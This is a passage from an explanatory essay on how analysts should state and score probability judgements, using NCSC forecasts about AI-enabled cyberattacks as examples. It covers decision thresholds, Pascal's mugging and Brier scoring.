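The NCSC published a successor, looking ahead to 2028, in November 2026. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's annual report that month called it "highly likely", which means 80–90% on the yardstick, that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. The headline of the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) was that the UK was "facing" AI-powered attacks on such infrastructure within two years. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) has "will face" in its headline and "likely" in its summary. A probability can be lost even in the agency's own headline, so it helps to put the number in the first sentence, where others are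 most likely to copy it.

Comparing official statements over time needs care too. Earlier in 2026, RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reported an NCSC judgement that by 2028 attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. The later "highly likely" judgement is about a different event, and one ransomware attack with AI-powered malware would be enough for it to come true. The change from "likely" to "highly likely" therefore doesn't show that the risk rose.

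### Probability and the decision to act

A grave risk can justify a precaution even when its probability is low, so analysts don't need to exaggerate it as "likely", though they may fear that nobody will act otherwise. Suppose a precaution costs 1 million and would avert a loss of 50 million. If the probability of that loss is p, the precaution saves 50 million × p on average, which is more than it costs if p is above 1/50, or 2%. An honest estimate of 4%, which is "remote" on the ICD 203 scale, is enough to justify it.

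If the precaution would prevent only half of the loss, the threshold rises to 4%. The threshold would be lower for a firm that couldn't survive losing 50 million, because that loss would hurt it more than 50 times as much as losing 1 million. The cost and the probability must cover the same period.

The rule also determines how precise the estimate has to be. If the range is 5% to 40%, the firm should take the precaution whatever the true figure is, so further research wouldn't change the decision. If the range is 1% to 10%, the threshold falls inside it, and better evidence could be worth paying for.

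Keeping the two steps apart protects the analyst's credibility. ODNI's standards forbid analysts from shaping an assessment to support a particular policy. An analyst who describes a 4% probability as "likely" also misleads every other reader, including those whose precautions are worth taking only if the probability is above 30%.

#### When the stakes are enormous

Critics worry that this reasoning can justify almost anything. If the possible loss is 50 billion rather than 50 million, the threshold for spending 1 million falls to 0.002%. Nobody can show that the chance of an AI-aided catastrophe is below that, so whoever describes the largest disaster wins the argument. In an extreme version, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises an enormous reward in return for your wallet, and the size of the reward is supposed to outweigh how unlikely you are to receive it.

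One reply is that the probability should usually fall as the claimed loss grows, because huge losses are rarer than moderate ones. If losses ten times as large are ten times as rare, describing a larger disaster doesn't strengthen the case for spending. But this pattern comes from past losses and may not hold for a new technology.

It also helps to ask how wrong the estimate could be before the decision would change. An estimate of 10% against a threshold of 2% could be five times too high and the precaution would still break even. An estimate of 0.003% against a threshold of 0.002% has almost no margin for error. The evidence about AI misuse can't distinguish 0.003% from a tenth of that, so the decision rests on a guess.

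Budgets also limit the argument. If twenty remote catastrophes each seem to justify spending the same million, the money should go where the evidence is strongest or where it does the most good.

Ignoring every probability below a fixed cutoff is too crude, because small risks add up. With 100 independent risks of 1% each, there is a 63% chance that at least one happens, but a 2% cutoff would ignore them all. ODNI instead considers alternatives particularly important when an unlikely event could have a severe impact.

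These replies weaken the worry but don't remove it. For a danger such as an AI-aided biological attack, where the record of incidents provides so little evidence, the analyst should give a wide range and admit that its lower end is a guess. Decision-makers can then favour precautions that would be worth having anyway, such as better detection of disease outbreaks, which would also help against natural epidemics.

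### Scoring judgements

The usual measure of accuracy for probability judgements is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. An analyst who gives an event a 70% chance scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, if it happens and 0.7², or 0.49, if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

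Analysts get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. An analyst who believes the chance is 70% and says so can expect a score of 0.21. If the same analyst says 90% to sound more alarming, the expected score worsens to 0.25. One result is weak evidence of an analyst's skill, because an event given a 70% chance should still not happen about three times in ten. A fair comparison between analysts therefore needs dozens of judgements.

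Scoring a judgement also requires it to state a numerical probability. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is …*, re-examined a study of 99 questions drawn from US intelligence products. The products didn't give usable probabilities, so five analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. These estimates had an average Brier score of 0.252 (lower is better), compared with 0.188 for a market in which US intelligence analysts traded on the outcomes. But the five analysts' estimates also tracked their own opinions, so the score partly reflected their views as well as the products. Their own forecasts, made before they read the products, scored 0.194, about as good as the market's.

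A question should also pass what forecasters call the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency with which hostile actors operate. This judgement would fail the test because it doesn't specify how large an increase counts.

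US agencies grade their products against ICD 203, but the grades may be a poor measure of accuracy. According to van Gelder, who studied the grading scale with a research group called the SWARM Project, evaluators score eight of the nine tradecraft standards from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent), but give the standard on accurate judgements a label instead of a number. A report can therefore earn high marks for its form even if its predictions turn out to be wrong. Some people who tried the scale also felt that it encouraged box-ticking.

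#### Events that may never come to light

For many judgements about misuse, we never learn whether they were right. Suppose nobody has reported an AI-run breach of the kind in the model assessment by 30 June 2028. Under the assessment's original assumptions, there would still be a 51% chance that one had happened. It would be unfair to score the 70% judgement as a failure, but leaving it out would mean counting only the cases that became public.

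Scoring the outcome as "no" whenever nothing becomes public also gives analysts a bad incentive. An analyst who believes there is a 70% chance of a breach, but only a 38% chance that a breach happens and becomes public, would get the best expected score by writing 38%. Over time, analysts would learn to report low probabilities for whatever is well hidden.

This is why the model assessment gives two probabilities. Anyone can score the 38% in July 2028. If a case has become public, it scores 0.38, and if not, 0.14. Scoring the 70% takes someone with more access, such as an auditor who can read the unpublished files of AI companies and incident-response firms. Even a random sample of those files would help show whether the assumed share and chance of publication were roughly right. Without such access, the analyst should mark the 70% as unresolved and keep it on file, because evidence about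 hidden programmes sometimes appears years later.
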